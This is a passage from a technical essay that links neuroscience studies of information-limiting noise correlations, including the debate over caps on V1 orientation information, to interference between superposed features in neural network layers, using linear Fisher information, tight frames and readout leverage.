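5. Repeat with other random divisions and average the results.

Each error is the sum of a shared part and a remainder, so X₁ = δ + φ₁ and X₂ = δ + φ₂. Differential correlations cause the shared part δ, which affects both halves equally. The remainders φ₁ and φ₂ come from noise that more neurons would average out. If the remainders are uncorrelated with each other and with δ, the covariance of X₁ and X₂ is the variance of δ, which is ε.

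Suppose we record 200 neurons from the earlier example with ε = 1 square degree. A decoder that reads half of them has an error variance of 2, of which 1 is shared with a decoder that reads the other half. A decoder that reads all 200 has an error variance of 1.5, so using that as the estimate of ε would overstate it by 50%. The covariance between the errors of the two half-decoders is 1, which equals ε. When there is no limiting noise, the measured covariance can come out slightly negative, so the average over many measurements can be zero.

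In simulations, Le and Wei added fluctuations that scaled all neurons' responses up or down together. These produced large noise correlations but almost no correlation between the errors of the two decoders. With limited data, the test also did better than earlier methods. When the cap was high, the dimension reduction used by Rumyantsev and colleagues underestimated it, and the extrapolation used by Kafashan and colleagues gave unstable results.

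Le and Wei then applied the test to existing recordings:

| Recording | Neurons | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse head-direction cells | 100–200 | 8.15° |
| Mouse V1, all orientations | mostly 10,000–20,000 | 0.82° |
| Mouse V1, 43–47° | mostly 10,000–20,000 | 0.26° |

The last column gives √ε, the typical error that would remain with unlimited neurons. For head-direction cells, which track where an animal is facing, the estimate varied little across 42 sessions and changed little once the test used more than 50 neurons. The standard model of these cells also gives a good reason to expect a cap. In this model, activity forms a bump on a ring, and noise moves the bump around the ring just as a turn of the animal's head would.

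The V1 limits are much lower than earlier estimates, which were mostly above 5 degrees. Le and Wei suggest that this is partly because the earlier estimates came from smaller recordings. When they applied ordinary decoding to about 1,000 or fewer of the neurons that Stringer and colleagues recorded, the apparent limit was about 4 degrees.

They also reanalysed the prefrontal recordings of Bartolo and colleagues. They measured d′, the distance between the average readouts for the two targets in units of their standard deviation. Decoding all the neurons gave a d′ of about 7. The split-half test gave a limit between 10 and 14, well below what Bartolo and colleagues had extrapolated from the same recordings. With all the neurons included, 40 milliseconds of activity gave almost as high a limit as 300 milliseconds. The limiting noise therefore seems to persist over time, so using a longer stretch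 of activity does little to average it out.

### Doubts about the split-half estimates

The journal eLife published the paper with an assessment that the work is valuable but the evidence for the method's robustness is incomplete. The editors asked for concerns about bias to be resolved and for tests of how the results depend on the numbers of neurons and trials.

One reviewer questioned the assumption that φ₁ and φ₂ are uncorrelated. Shared noise that doesn't cap information still affects both halves until there are enough neurons to remove it, which may take a very large population if the noise has many independent components. For example, the population with shared noise 5 degrees from f′ has no cap, so the correct answer is 0 degrees at every size. The table shows what the split-half test would give instead.

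| Neurons | Estimated limit, best weights | Estimated limit, correlations ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96° | 1.00° |
| 10,000 | 0.72° | 1.00° |
| 100,000 | 0.21° | 1.00° |

The false limit slowly disappears as the population grows if the decoders use the best weights, but it persists if they ignore correlations, because both halves keep making an error that a better readout would remove. Le and Wei used the regression method of Stringer and colleagues for V1, but their standard decoder for continuous stimuli treats the neurons' noise as independent, so a stable estimate may reflect a limit of the decoders rather than of the neurons.

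The same reviewer pointed out that both decoders learn from the same trials. If the mouse happened to be more alert when the training trials showed one orientation than when they showed another, both decoders would adjust to this coincidence, and their errors on new trials would be correlated even without limiting noise. Training the two decoders on separate trials would prevent this.

Another reviewer asked about the number of trials. The narrow-range experiment had about 1,000 trials per degree, while the experiment with all orientations had only about 12. When Le and Wei reduced the narrow-range data to match, the estimate from the same neurons rose from 0.26 to about 0.6 degrees. The 0.82-degree estimate might therefore fall with more trials. The narrow-range estimate is less likely to fall further, because it stopped falling after about 150 trials per degree.

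### Growth without a cap

Moosavi and colleagues analysed the same narrow-range recordings that gave the estimate of 0.26 degrees. They split the trials into those with orientations up to 45 degrees and those above, and studied how well the activity of V1 neurons in five mice could separate the two groups. They looked for regularities in the noise and the signal and calculated how information would grow if those regularities continued in larger populations, rather than fitting a curve to the information itself.

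They describe the noise with an exponent α, which measures how quickly the variance falls from the noisiest direction to the next ones. In a very large population, the variance along the i-th noisiest direction is proportional to N/i^(1+α). In one mouse α was 0.164, so the tenth noisiest direction would have about 7% of the variance of the noisiest.

A second exponent, γ, describes how the signal is distributed across directions. Each direction's share of the squared signal, cos²θᵢ, is proportional to its noise variance raised to the power γ. If γ is 0, all directions have equal shares, and higher values concentrate the signal in the noisiest directions. In the same mouse, γ was 1.415, so the signal lay mostly along noisy directions.

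Was it concentrated there enough to cap the information? A direction contributes its squared signal divided by its noise variance. Combining the two rules, the contribution of the i-th direction is proportional to

1/i^((1+α)(γ−1))

The sum of these contributions stays finite only if the exponent is greater than 1. Here it is 1.164 × 0.415, or about 0.48, so the sum grows roughly as N^0.52. With this α, γ would have to exceed 1.86 to produce a cap.

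The estimates for all five mice were on the unbounded side, and they stayed there after Moosavi and colleagues corrected for biases due to limited trials. The correction lowered the averages to α = 0.10 and γ = 1.26. Growth as N^0.52 is close to square-root growth. Ten times as many neurons carry about 3.3 times as much information, and halving the typical error takes about 15 times as many neurons.

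### The dispute over extrapolation

Moosavi and colleagues argue that earlier studies found caps because of the way they extrapolated. Fitting the formula I₀/(1 + εI₀) to data cannot establish a cap, however good the fit, because ε is unknown and I₀ could be any function that grows without limit. A suitable choice of I₀ can make the formula match almost any growth curve over a finite range. Stringer and colleagues had extrapolated their decoding performance with a curve of the form c₁ + c₂/N, which also levels off by construction whenever c₁ is positive. (They had expected the resulting limit to be conservative.)

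The criticism of Rumyantsev and colleagues concerns their use of dimension reduction. Moosavi and colleagues applied the same method to simulated neurons whose information grows without bound, and the estimate still levelled off. The growth in such a population can come from small contributions along many directions, and an analysis that keeps only a few dimensions can miss most of them. Rumyantsev and colleagues had tested their method on simulated neurons without a cap and seen no false plateau, but the shared noise in that test was a single fluctuation common to all neurons, while real noise has many more components.

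These are good reasons to doubt the earlier caps, but the claim of unbounded growth is also an extrapolation. Each group contained only about 1,900 to 2,700 trials, and Moosavi and colleagues estimated γ from subsets of 1,000 to 2,500 neurons, although the recordings contained around 20,000. A weak differential component could have little effect on the exponents in subsets of that size and still dominate in a much larger population. Moosavi and colleagues also caution that high values of γ are hard to estimate, because the signal along the quieter directions becomes too small to measure reliably.

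### Can both 2026 results be right?

The 0.26-degree estimate and the square-root growth are easier to reconcile than they appear. Let I(N) be the information in N neurons, and suppose the decoder for each half uses the best weights. Averaging the two estimates gives a readout of the whole population, which cannot be more accurate than the best one. It follows that

covariance of the two errors ≥ 2/I(N) − 1/I(N/2)

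When information grows in proportion to N, the right-hand side is zero. With differential correlations and otherwise independent noise, it equals ε. If information grows as N^0.52, the right-hand side is 57% of the squared error of the best readout of all N neurons. The split-half test would then give a positive result at every population size, even though information has no cap.

A positive covariance therefore shows that information grows more slowly than N, which both papers accept. Information is capped only if the covariance settles at a positive value as the population grows. If information grows as N^0.52, the estimated limit should fall by about 30% between 5,000 and 20,000 neurons. In the narrow-range recordings, Le and Wei's estimate drifted slightly downward beyond 5,000 neurons. They attribute the drift to the difficulty of measuring such a small amount of noise, but the estimate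 could also have still been falling toward zero.

Some cap must exist, because the retina provides only limited information about the stimulus. Moosavi and colleagues acknowledge this limit but leave it out of their theory. Information could follow their power law in every population recorded so far and still level off in larger ones, perhaps only in those with more neurons than V1 contains. Researchers could look for this leveling off by training the two decoders on separate trials and measuring the covariance in larger populations.

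The difference may be modest for V1 itself. If V1 has 300,000 neurons and the power law holds for all of them, they carry about four times as much information as 20,000 neurons do, so the typical error is half as large.

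## What counts as noise when a network is deterministic?

A trained network usually gives the same activation every time it receives the same input. If we repeated one input, as experimenters repeat a stimulus, every readout would therefore look perfectly precise. Yet a readout of one feature can still be wrong on many inputs because of interference from other features.

To treat these errors as noise, we have to let the input vary. We fix the value of feature i, collect the inputs that share this value, and count the differences between their activations as noise. For example, French texts share the feature of being in French but differ in topic, tone and other features, so their activations differ too.

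Neuroscientists make the same choice when they decode one property of a stimulus while others vary. For example, *Representational untangling by the firing rate nonlinearity in V1 simple cells* uses a linear decoder to estimate the orientation of stripes and treats their spacing and position as nuisance variables.

### Matching the terms

| Neural population | Layer of a network |
|---|---|
| Stimulus s | Value fᵢ of one feature |
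| Repeated trials with the same s | Different inputs with the same fᵢ |
| Average response f(s) | Average activation over inputs with the same fᵢ |
| Signal direction f′ | Feature direction wᵢ, if features are uncorrelated |
| Noise covariance Σ | Covariance that the other features produce |
| Number of neurons N | Width m |

Suppose the features vary independently with variance σ², and let W be the m × d matrix whose columns are the feature directions. The activation then has covariance σ²WWᵀ across all inputs. Fixing feature i removes its own contribution and leaves

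Σ = σ²(WWᵀ − wᵢwᵢᵀ)

For the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, WWᵀ is 2.5 times the identity matrix. The noise for feature 1 therefore has variance 1.5σ² along w₁, which is the cross-talk found earlier, and 2.5σ² perpendicular to w₁.

Each interfering feature j contributes σ²wⱼwⱼᵀ to this covariance. If feature j had the same direction as feature i, this term would be a differential correlation with ε = σ². In the pentagon, no other feature has the same direction as feature 1, but the other four together add noise in every direction of the plane, so a linear readout cannot avoid it.

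The match between the number of neurons and network width is less exact than the others, because a wider network is a separate population and may represent different features.

In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained toy networks of different widths on 10,000 features, with about 50 active on each input. In narrow layers, many features had vectors of almost zero length, although all features were equally common and equally important. Wider layers represented more features, and layers above a critical width represented all of them. Below that width, widening a layer therefore also adds sources of interference, whereas recording another neuron adds no new source of noise to the neurons already recorded.

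### Cross-talk in models of memory

Theorists of memory have long treated traces of other stored items as noise. A Hopfield network, for example, has N units that each take the value +1 or −1, and it stores p patterns in the connections between them. The strength of the connection between two units is the product of their values in each pattern, summed over all the patterns and divided by N. To recall a pattern, the network starts from a damaged version of it, and the units take turns switching to the sign of their total input. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology (2025)* describes recall as picking out one pattern's signal from the noise of the others.

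When the network is exactly in one of its stored patterns, each unit's total input is its correct value plus cross-talk from the other patterns. If the patterns are random, the cross-talk has a variance of about α = p/N, the number of patterns per unit. Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, gives the resulting estimate of the chance that a unit's input has the wrong sign:

P(error) ≈ Φ(−1/√α)

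Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. The estimate is 0.4% at α = 0.138 and 1.3% at α = 0.2, so we might expect recall to get worse only gradually.

Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing infinite numbers of patterns in a spin-glass model of neural networks*, found that the network's memory collapses when α exceeds about 0.14. The simple estimate misses this because, as Dehghani explains, it treats the cross-talk terms as more independent than they are and considers only a network that is exactly in the stored pattern. During recall, a unit with the wrong value changes the input to all the others, so errors feed back into the noise. At α = 0.138, the full equations give an effective noise variance of about 0.21, and about 1.6% of the units are wrong. With slightly more patterns, the network no longer settles near the one it should recall.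 The same concern applies to a network with many layers, since each layer computes its features from activations that already contain interference.

Vector-symbolic memories store a list in one vector of N numbers. Plate's holographic reduced representations, from the 1990s, are an early example. Each possible item has its own random vector. To store a list, the memory transforms each item's vector to mark its position, then adds up the transformed vectors. To find the item at a given position, a readout reverses the transformation for that position and compares the result with the vector of every possible item.

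Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018), in *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, showed that one formula describes many of these models. With M items in the list, the correct item's score exceeds the average score of a wrong item by

s = √(N/M)

standard deviations of the cross-talk. With 1,000 neurons and 40 items, s is 5, and a readout that chooses among 27 symbols is right about 99.5% of the time. With 250 items, s is 2 and the readout is right only about half the time. Random noise in the neurons has the same kind of effect as cross-talk. If every neuron adds independent noise at each step, as variable as the entries of the item vectors, s falls by a factor of √2.

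If each position holds an item only with probability p, the formula becomes s = √(N/(Mp)), because empty positions add no cross-talk. This version also applies to superposition. If 10,000 features have random directions in 1,000 dimensions and 50 of them are active with value 1, the cross-talk on an inactive feature has a variance of about 50/1,000 = 0.05, and s is about 4.5.

Guo and colleagues use a similar formula for their toy networks. The squared overlap between two features averages 1/m for random directions, but they use the smallest average possible for the number of features, (d − m)/(m(d − 1)), which is 10% smaller in this example. They also treat the cross-talk as Gaussian and independent of the feature's own value. Their predictions still matched the trained networks' errors well.

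The formula for s assumes that the entries of the item vectors are random and independent, both within a vector and between vectors. Frady and colleagues caution that this breaks down for extremely long lists, where the formula is too optimistic. In the memory models, the randomness comes from the choice of vectors, whereas a trained network has one fixed set of directions. If features i and j overlap by 0.3 in a trained network, the reading of i is off by 0.3 every time j is active with value 1. The error looks random only because j is active on some inputs and not on others.

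### Where interference differs from ordinary noise

Sparse features produce errors that are far from Gaussian. Suppose each feature in the pentagon is independently active on 5% of inputs, always with value 1, and a readout along w₁ measures feature 1. The interference is then as follows:

| Other active features | Share of inputs | Interference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 0 |
| One neighbouring feature | 8.6% | 0.31 |
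| One far feature | 8.6% | −0.81 |
| Two or more | 1.4% | varies |

The interference has a standard deviation of about 0.27. It leaves four out of five readings unchanged, while Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation would disturb almost all of them. Linear Fisher information is the same in both cases because it depends only on the covariance, but a nonlinear readout can use the difference. The Gaussian description becomes more accurate when many features with small overlaps are active at once, as in the networks of Guo and colleagues.

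The contribution fⱼwⱼ that acts as noise when reading feature i is also the signal for reading feature j. An observer who knew the values of all the other features could subtract their contributions and, if the features account for the whole activation, recover fᵢ exactly. A neuron's private noise can't be subtracted this way, because nothing else in the recording reveals its value. The covariance Σ therefore describes how uncertain fᵢ is for an observer who knows how the other features usually vary but not their values on this input.

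How much features vary depends on the dataset. Consider a feature that is 1 when a text contains computer code and 0 otherwise. If half of the texts contain code, its variance is 0.25. If 1% do, its variance is about 0.01, so it contributes about 25 times less noise to every feature it overlaps with, even though the network and its feature directions are the same. An experimenter's choice of stimuli can also change the noise in a brain, but some of that noise remains when the stimulus stays the same. In a deterministic network, all the noise comes from differences between inputs, so a measurement of interference is hard to interpret unless we know which inputs were used.

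### Correlated features change the signal direction

So far the other features have varied independently of feature i. If they are correlated with it, then a change in fᵢ usually comes with changes in them, and the average activation no longer moves along wᵢ alone. Averaging h over all inputs on which feature i has the value x gives

E[h | fᵢ = x] = x wᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} E[fⱼ | fᵢ = x] wⱼ

Here Σ_{j≠i} is a sum over the other features, and E[fⱼ | fᵢ = x] is the average value of feature j on those inputs. Suppose this average changes linearly with x. Its slope is then βⱼᵢ = Cov(fⱼ, fᵢ)/Var(fᵢ), and the signal direction is

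f′ = wᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} βⱼᵢ wⱼ

If feature i is uncorrelated with the others, every βⱼᵢ is zero and f′ equals wᵢ. For features that are either 0 or 1, f′ is the average activation with feature i minus the average without it, and βⱼᵢ is how often feature j is active with feature i minus how often it is active without it.

For example, suppose feature 1 equals 1 when a text is in French and feature 2 equals 1 when it mentions Paris. Their directions are w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), and 60% of the French texts and 10% of the others mention Paris. The average activation is then (1, 0.6) for French texts and (0, 0.1) for the rest. The signal direction is the difference between these averages, (1, 0.5), which is about 27 degrees away from w₁ even though w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular.

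Researchers often estimate a feature's direction by subtracting the average activation without the feature from the average with it. Here they would get (1, 0.5). Adding this vector to an activation to make a text register as French would also raise the reading for Paris by 0.5.

It also changes what it means for a readout to be unbiased. In the neural case, the condition was vᵀf′ = 1. The weights (1, 0) satisfy it here, but so do the weights (0, 2), which respond only to Paris. Their output averages exactly 1 higher for French texts than for others, but it would not change if a text about Paris were translated from French into English. For a readout to respond correctly when only feature 1 changes, we need vᵀw₁ = 1, which rules out (0, 2).

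An experimenter can usually avoid this problem by varying the stimulus independently of everything else. Someone studying a network on natural text has to either accept the correlations in the text or construct inputs that break them.

Correlation also changes the noise, because fixing fᵢ removes the part of feature j that fᵢ predicts linearly. If their correlation is 0.8, only 36% of feature j's variance remains as noise on average. Interference can also make a reading more accurate, as with "December" and "Christmas", but Prieto and colleagues note that this benefit becomes less reliable on inputs whose correlations differ from those in the training data. *Dynamic Capacity Estimation in Hopfield Networks (2017)* reports a similar effect in memory models, where cross-talk depends on how the stored patterns are correlated and can be constructive or destructive.

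Theories of superposition often leave out correlations between features. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition (2026)* studies how superposition affects comparisons between networks. If two networks arrange their features differently, their activations can look less alike than the features they represent. The theory assumes that features are independent and have equal variance. The paper acknowledges that real features occur together and leaves the size of that effect to future work.

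### Ambiguity in the input

Interference makes it hard to recover fᵢ from the activation. But even someone who knew fᵢ exactly might not know the property of the world that it represents, because the input may be ambiguous. Suppose that a network estimates people's ages from photographs, and let fᵢ be the age a person appears to be. If a is the person's true age, then fᵢ = a + δ, where δ is the difference between apparent and true age. The activation is

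h = (a + δ)wᵢ + contributions of other features

Suppose that everyone photographed is 40 years old, and that δ averages zero, has a standard deviation of 4 years and is independent of the other features. Then δ contributes 16 wᵢwᵢᵀ to the covariance of h. This is a differential correlation with ε = 16 square years, because a 40-year-old who looks 44 changes the activation exactly as a typical 44-year-old would. No unbiased linear readout of true age can have a typical error below 4 years, however wide the layer is.

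A readout may be able to correct part of an error like δ. If people with sun-damaged skin tend to look older than they are, and another feature represents sun damage, the readout could use that feature to adjust its estimate of age. But the information in the input still limits how accurate the estimate can be, as it does in a brain.

Kanitscheider and colleagues tested their method for measuring Fisher information on a simulation with two separate sources of noise, the input and the neurons. The simulation starts with a 32-by-32-pixel image of stripes and adds random noise to every pixel. Each model neuron then filters the image, sets negative results to zero and adds its own random variability. Without the neurons' variability, the network would be deterministic and always respond in the same way to the same noisy image, but two noisy images of stripes at the same angle would still produce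 different responses.

In *Information Geometry of the Retinal Representation Manifold*, Ding, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a more realistic network, a convolutional one, to predict how neurons in a salamander's retina respond to natural images. They added independent noise to the images and to the units in each layer. With only a few adjustable noise settings, the model closely matched the noise correlations in the retinal recordings. They attribute this match to noise travelling through the same connections as the signal. The direction of activity that best distinguished similar images was often close to the noisiest direction.

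They conclude that noise correlations in the retina limit information. The alignment suggests that the correlations are harmful, but rough alignment is not enough to cap the information. Some of the noise also entered after the image, so the result does not isolate ambiguity in the input.

Ambiguity and interference have different remedies. A second photograph of the same person could reduce the uncertainty about their age, but interference could still distort the reading of each photograph. A wider layer could reduce that interference without making either photograph more informative. Later layers cannot resolve the ambiguity because they receive no other evidence about the person, but they may be able to remove interference if the activation they receive contains enough information to tell the features apart.

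## How much can a linear readout recover through interference?

For independent features, simple formulas give the share of each feature's variation that a linear readout can recover. This share depends on the layer's width m, the number of features d and how evenly the feature directions are spread. As before, the other features count as noise. We assume for now that every feature has variance σ² and that the features account for the whole activation.

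### Information about one feature

An unbiased readout of feature i uses weights v with vᵀwᵢ = 1. Across all inputs, its output has variance σ²vᵀWWᵀv. Feature i itself supplies σ² of this, and the rest is interference. The smallest value that vᵀWWᵀv can take is 1/ℓᵢ, where

ℓᵢ = wᵢᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹wᵢ

The interference therefore has a variance of at least σ²(1/ℓᵢ − 1), and the linear Fisher information is the inverse of this:

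I = ℓᵢ / (σ²(1 − ℓᵢ))

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) derives this minimum and calls ℓᵢ the leverage of feature i. Leverage lies between 0 and 1, and when it is 1, a linear readout can avoid interference entirely.

In a tight frame, the features together produce the same variance in every direction, so WWᵀ is d/m times the identity matrix. Every feature then has leverage m/d, and

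I = m / (σ²(d − m))

Another common measure is R², the share of a feature's variance that an estimate explains. The best linear estimate shrinks the best unbiased reading toward the feature's average. If the interference has variance V, the R² of this estimate is σ²/(σ² + V), which equals ℓᵢ. In a tight frame, the best linear R² is therefore m/d.

We can check the formula on two small layers. In the first, two features have opposite directions in one dimension, so the activation is f₁ − f₂. When we read f₁, the noise is −f₂, which has variance σ², so the information should be 1/σ². The formula gives the same value with d = 2 and m = 1, and the best linear R² is 0.5. In the second, five features form a pentagon in a plane. The formula gives 2/(3σ²), which is the inverse of the cross-talk variance of 1.5σ² found earlier, and the best linear R² is 0.4.

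These values do not depend on how sparse the features are. Shi and colleagues point out that the best linear R² for the two opposed features is 0.5 whether they are active on half of all inputs or almost none.

A linear readout can detect features well even when its R² is low. In the earlier example of 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, if the directions form a tight frame and each feature is active with value 1 on 0.5% of inputs, R² is only 0.1. But an active feature's reading is on average 4.7 standard deviations higher than an inactive one's. If the interference is roughly Gaussian, a threshold at 0.5 misses fewer than 1% of active features and wrongly flags about 0.9% of inactive ones. Those false flags amount to about 90 features per input, more than the 50 that are active on average.

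The same problem arises in mobile phone networks that use code-division multiple access (CDMA), where many phones transmit at once, each with its own code, and the receiver has to pick out one of them. *On the signal-to-interference ratio of CDMA systems in wireless communications* notes that the linear receiver with the smallest squared error also has the highest signal-to-interference ratio. For features, this means the readout with the best R² also recovers all the linear Fisher information. *Joint Receiver and Transmitter Optimization for Energy-Efficient CDMA Communications* (2007) covers systems with more users than code dimensions. The signal-to-interference ratio there has the form a/(1 − a), like the information formula above. When all users' signals arrive with equal power, the paper's procedure for adjusting the codes converges to a tight frame.

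### A fixed budget

If the feature directions span the whole space, the leverages of all d features sum to m. The average R² is therefore m/d for every such arrangement, and the arrangement affects only how R² is distributed across the features.

If three features lie in a plane with their directions 120 degrees apart, each has an R² of 2/3. If one feature instead has a dimension to itself and the other two point in opposite directions along the second dimension, the R² values are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, which also average 2/3.

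The average fraction of variance explained remains m/d even if the features have different variances, provided they are uncorrelated. This tightly limits what Prieto and colleagues call linear superposition, in which a linear decoder is enough to recover the features. If the decoder must explain at least 90% of each feature's variance, then m/d must be at least 0.9, so a layer of width 1,000 can represent at most 1,111 uncorrelated features.

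This limit need not hold for correlated features. If the two opposed features have correlation ρ, the best linear R² is (1 − ρ)/2, which rises to 0.9 when ρ = −0.8 and falls to 0.1 when ρ = 0.8. A layer can therefore make many correlated features linearly readable if they are suitably arranged, but the formulas for independent features do not apply to them.

The same ratio m/d appears when researchers compare two networks. Suppose two layers of width m represent the same d features along independent random directions. A linear readout of the first layer recovers only a share m/d of the feature variance, so it can predict only about that share of the variance in the second layer. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* derives the same ratio for two other common similarity measures when m is much smaller than d.

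### The least possible overlap

Unit-length directions cannot avoid a certain amount of overlap. If d is larger than m, then

Σ_{i≠j} (wᵢᵀwⱼ)² ≥ d(d − m)/m

where the sum counts each pair twice. The proof uses the matrix WᵀW, whose entries are all the inner products between directions. Its diagonal entries are 1, so its eigenvalues add up to d. As the directions lie in m dimensions, at most m eigenvalues can differ from zero. The sum of their squares, which equals the sum of all squared entries, is smallest when these m eigenvalues are equal. It is then d²/m, and subtracting the d diagonal entries leaves the bound. *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (2009) traces the whole family of such bounds to this kind of counting of dimensions.

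Only tight frames reach the minimum, as *Low coherence unit norm tight frames* (2018) states in an equivalent form. The pentagon reaches its bound of 7.5. Each of its five features has two squared overlaps of 0.095 and two of 0.655, which add up to 1.5 per feature and 7.5 in total.

Dividing the bound by the number of terms gives the minimum average squared overlap, (d − m)/(m(d − 1)). At least one pair must overlap by the square root of this value or more. For the pentagon the square root is 0.61, but the largest overlap is 0.81, so the pentagon reaches the bound on the total but not the bound on the largest overlap. Three directions 120 degrees apart reach both because all their overlaps are equally large.

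Borobia and colleagues show that the same lower limit on average squared cross-talk applies to any set of unbiased linear readouts, even if their weights differ from the feature directions. They also show why the readouts have to be unbiased. For the three directions 120 degrees apart, multiplying the weights by 1/10 or 1/20 reduces the largest cross-talk to 0.05, a tenth of the supposed minimum of 0.5. But this also shrinks the signal, and scaling the signal back up returns the largest cross-talk to 0.5.

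The lowest average cross-talk a linear readout can achieve for a particular layer depends on how evenly leverage is spread. Random directions give an almost perfectly even spread. Borobia and colleagues generated seven sets of random directions, with 4.5 to 85 features per dimension, and the best linear readout came within 0.05% of the minimum every time. Being close to the minimum is therefore no evidence that a network has learned an efficient arrangement.

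They then examined 40 released matrices of learned directions, 24 of them from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations into sparse features. The least cross-talk was 0.6% to 20% above the minimum, and always higher than for random directions of the same number and dimension. When they trained sparse autoencoders on a randomly initialised copy of a model, the excess fell to between 0.4% and 0.7%, so most of the excess came from what the original model had learned.

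The tight-frame formula thus seems to be a fair approximation for these matrices, at least on average, but it can fail badly elsewhere. In small networks that Borobia and colleagues trained with a squared-error loss, even the best linear readout had 19 to 32 times the minimum cross-talk.

### Tied and untied readouts

A tied readout uses a feature's own direction as its weights, while an untied readout can use any weights. Toy networks often have tied readouts because they reuse the same matrix to compress and reconstruct the features.

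In a tight frame, the best untied weights for feature i are the tied weights wᵢ multiplied by m/d. For the pentagon, the tied readout has a squared error of 1.5σ², worse than the σ² from always guessing the feature's average value. Multiplying the readings by 0.4 reduces the error to 0.6σ², of which 0.24σ² comes from interference and 0.36σ² from shrinking the signal. Shi and colleagues show that, in any tight frame with more features than dimensions, the tied error is d/m times the best untied error.

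Rescaling reduces the readout's errors by moving its estimates closer to the average, but it adds no information. It changes the signal and the interference by the same factor, so it cannot help distinguish a weak feature from an active neighbour.

When the directions do not form a tight frame, an untied readout can remove interference. For example, let feature 1 have direction (1, 0), and let features 2 and 3 have directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). The tied readout of feature 1 picks up interference with variance 0.72σ². The weights (1, −0.75) are at right angles to both other directions, so they return f₁ exactly. The second neuron does not respond to feature 1, but the readout uses its activity to subtract the interference, as it did with the untuned neuron in the two-neuron example.

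Random directions are an intermediate case. With 1,000 features in 400 dimensions, the tied readout's interference has variance 2.5σ² on average, while the best untied readout gets close to 1.5σ², the value for a tight frame. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the figures are about 10σ² and 9σ², so the best untied readout reduces the variance by only about 10%, compared with nearly 40% in the first example.

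When the feature directions are random, it also matters less whether the features are independent. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) analyses the tied readout for random directions and allows any correlations between the active features' values, as long as the values lie between −1 and 1 and do not depend on the directions. Since the overlaps are equally likely to be positive or negative, the effects of these correlations cancel when averaged over choices of directions. If k other features are active, the squared interference is at most k/m on average. However, a trained network has only one set of directions, for which these effects may not cancel.

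### Three ways to add neurons

In a brain, studying a larger population usually means recording more of the existing neurons. In a network, it could also mean widening the layer, either with the same features or with more of them. These changes have different effects on how much information a linear readout can recover.

**Reading more of one layer.** Suppose an observer reads n of the m neurons in a layer whose feature directions form a tight frame. Across inputs, the neurons' activities are uncorrelated and each has variance σ²d/m. If feature i's direction is spread evenly over the neurons, these n neurons contain a share n/m of its squared length. Its leverage within the subset is then n/d, and the information is

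I = n / (σ²(d − n))

The formula is approximate for a random subset, because the subset may contain slightly more or less of a given direction. It also holds approximately for random directions.

The curve bends upward, so each new neuron adds more information than the last. Each neuron's activity gives one equation for the d unknown feature values, and d independent equations would determine all of them. A layer with fewer neurons than features gives the observer fewer than d equations, but each added neuron brings the observer closer to that number.

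If a network of width m represents d features in a tight frame, its information is m/(σ²(d − m)), which increases as the layer widens with the same features. Reading 200 neurons of a wide layer is therefore about as informative as reading all of a 200-neuron layer with the same features. When the width reaches d, the features can have perpendicular directions and the interference disappears.

Widening a layer can also increase the number of features it represents. In the toy networks of Guo and colleagues, the critical width, above which a layer represents every feature, grows roughly in proportion to k log(d/k), where k is the average number of active features. The number of represented features per dimension was highest around this width, so widening the layer reduced that number only beyond it.

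If the number of features grows in proportion to the layer's width, the load d/m stays constant, and so does the information, 1/(σ²(d/m − 1)). With 2.5 features per neuron, the information is 2/(3σ²) whether the layer has 2 neurons or 2,000.

The table compares these cases with two kinds of neural noise, taking σ² = 1. When the noise is independent, each neuron contributes 0.001 units of information. The next column adds differential correlations with ε = 1.

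| Neurons | Interference, 1,000 features | Independent noise | With differential correlations | Interference, 2.5 features per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 400 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 800 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

The information in the last column is constant for a different reason than the one that caps information in a brain. We can scale the activations so that every neuron has a slope of 1 or −1 with respect to feature i at every width, which leaves the information unchanged. Each neuron then has a noise variance of σ²(d − 1), because all the other features contribute to it. As d grows with the width, the noise grows in proportion to the width in every direction.

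That cannot happen when an experimenter records more neurons from one brain, so Moosavi and colleagues' subsampling theorem does not apply here.

### Can the covariance show that interference is differential?

The noise covariance at a single population size cannot settle whether interference is differential. Whenever the information I is finite and greater than zero, we can split the noise covariance as

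Σ = Σ₀ + (1/I) f′f′ᵀ

The proof is the same as for the subsampling theorem. Every unbiased readout has a variance of at least 1/I under Σ, and the second term contributes exactly 1/I, so the remaining variance, which comes from Σ₀, is never negative.

This works even for neurons with independent noise, such as the 100 input neurons in the earlier example, which had an information of 1 per square degree. We can split their noise into differential correlations with ε = 1 square degree and a remainder whose correlations cancel the differential ones.

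In the pentagon, we can write the noise covariance matrix for feature 1 in two equivalent ways. One is differential correlations with ε = 1.5σ² plus noise with variance 2.5σ² perpendicular to w₁. The other is noise with variance 2.5σ² in every direction minus σ²w₁w₁ᵀ, where the subtracted term amounts to differential correlations with ε = −σ².

Measuring more neurons can distinguish true differential correlations from interference. With true differential correlations, one positive value of ε fits every subset of neurons, however large, and the information calculated from the remaining noise keeps growing as neurons are added. With interference in a layer of 1,000 features, the largest differential component we can split off falls from 9σ² with 100 neurons to 4σ² with 200 and 1.5σ² with 400. The negative value of ε, −σ², is the same in all three cases.

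This negative value would also show up in the graph that Kafashan and colleagues used to estimate a cap. For a subset of a tight frame, 1/I = σ²d/n − σ², so plotting 1/I against 1/n gives a straight line, as it does for differential correlations with otherwise independent noise. But the line reaches −σ² at 1/n = 0, whereas a cap would give a positive value there.

### What a split-half test would show

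The split-half test compares the errors of two decoders that read different halves of a population. In a layer, the test would use many inputs instead of repeated trials. Suppose both decoders are unbiased and respond to the same feature i, and the features vary independently.
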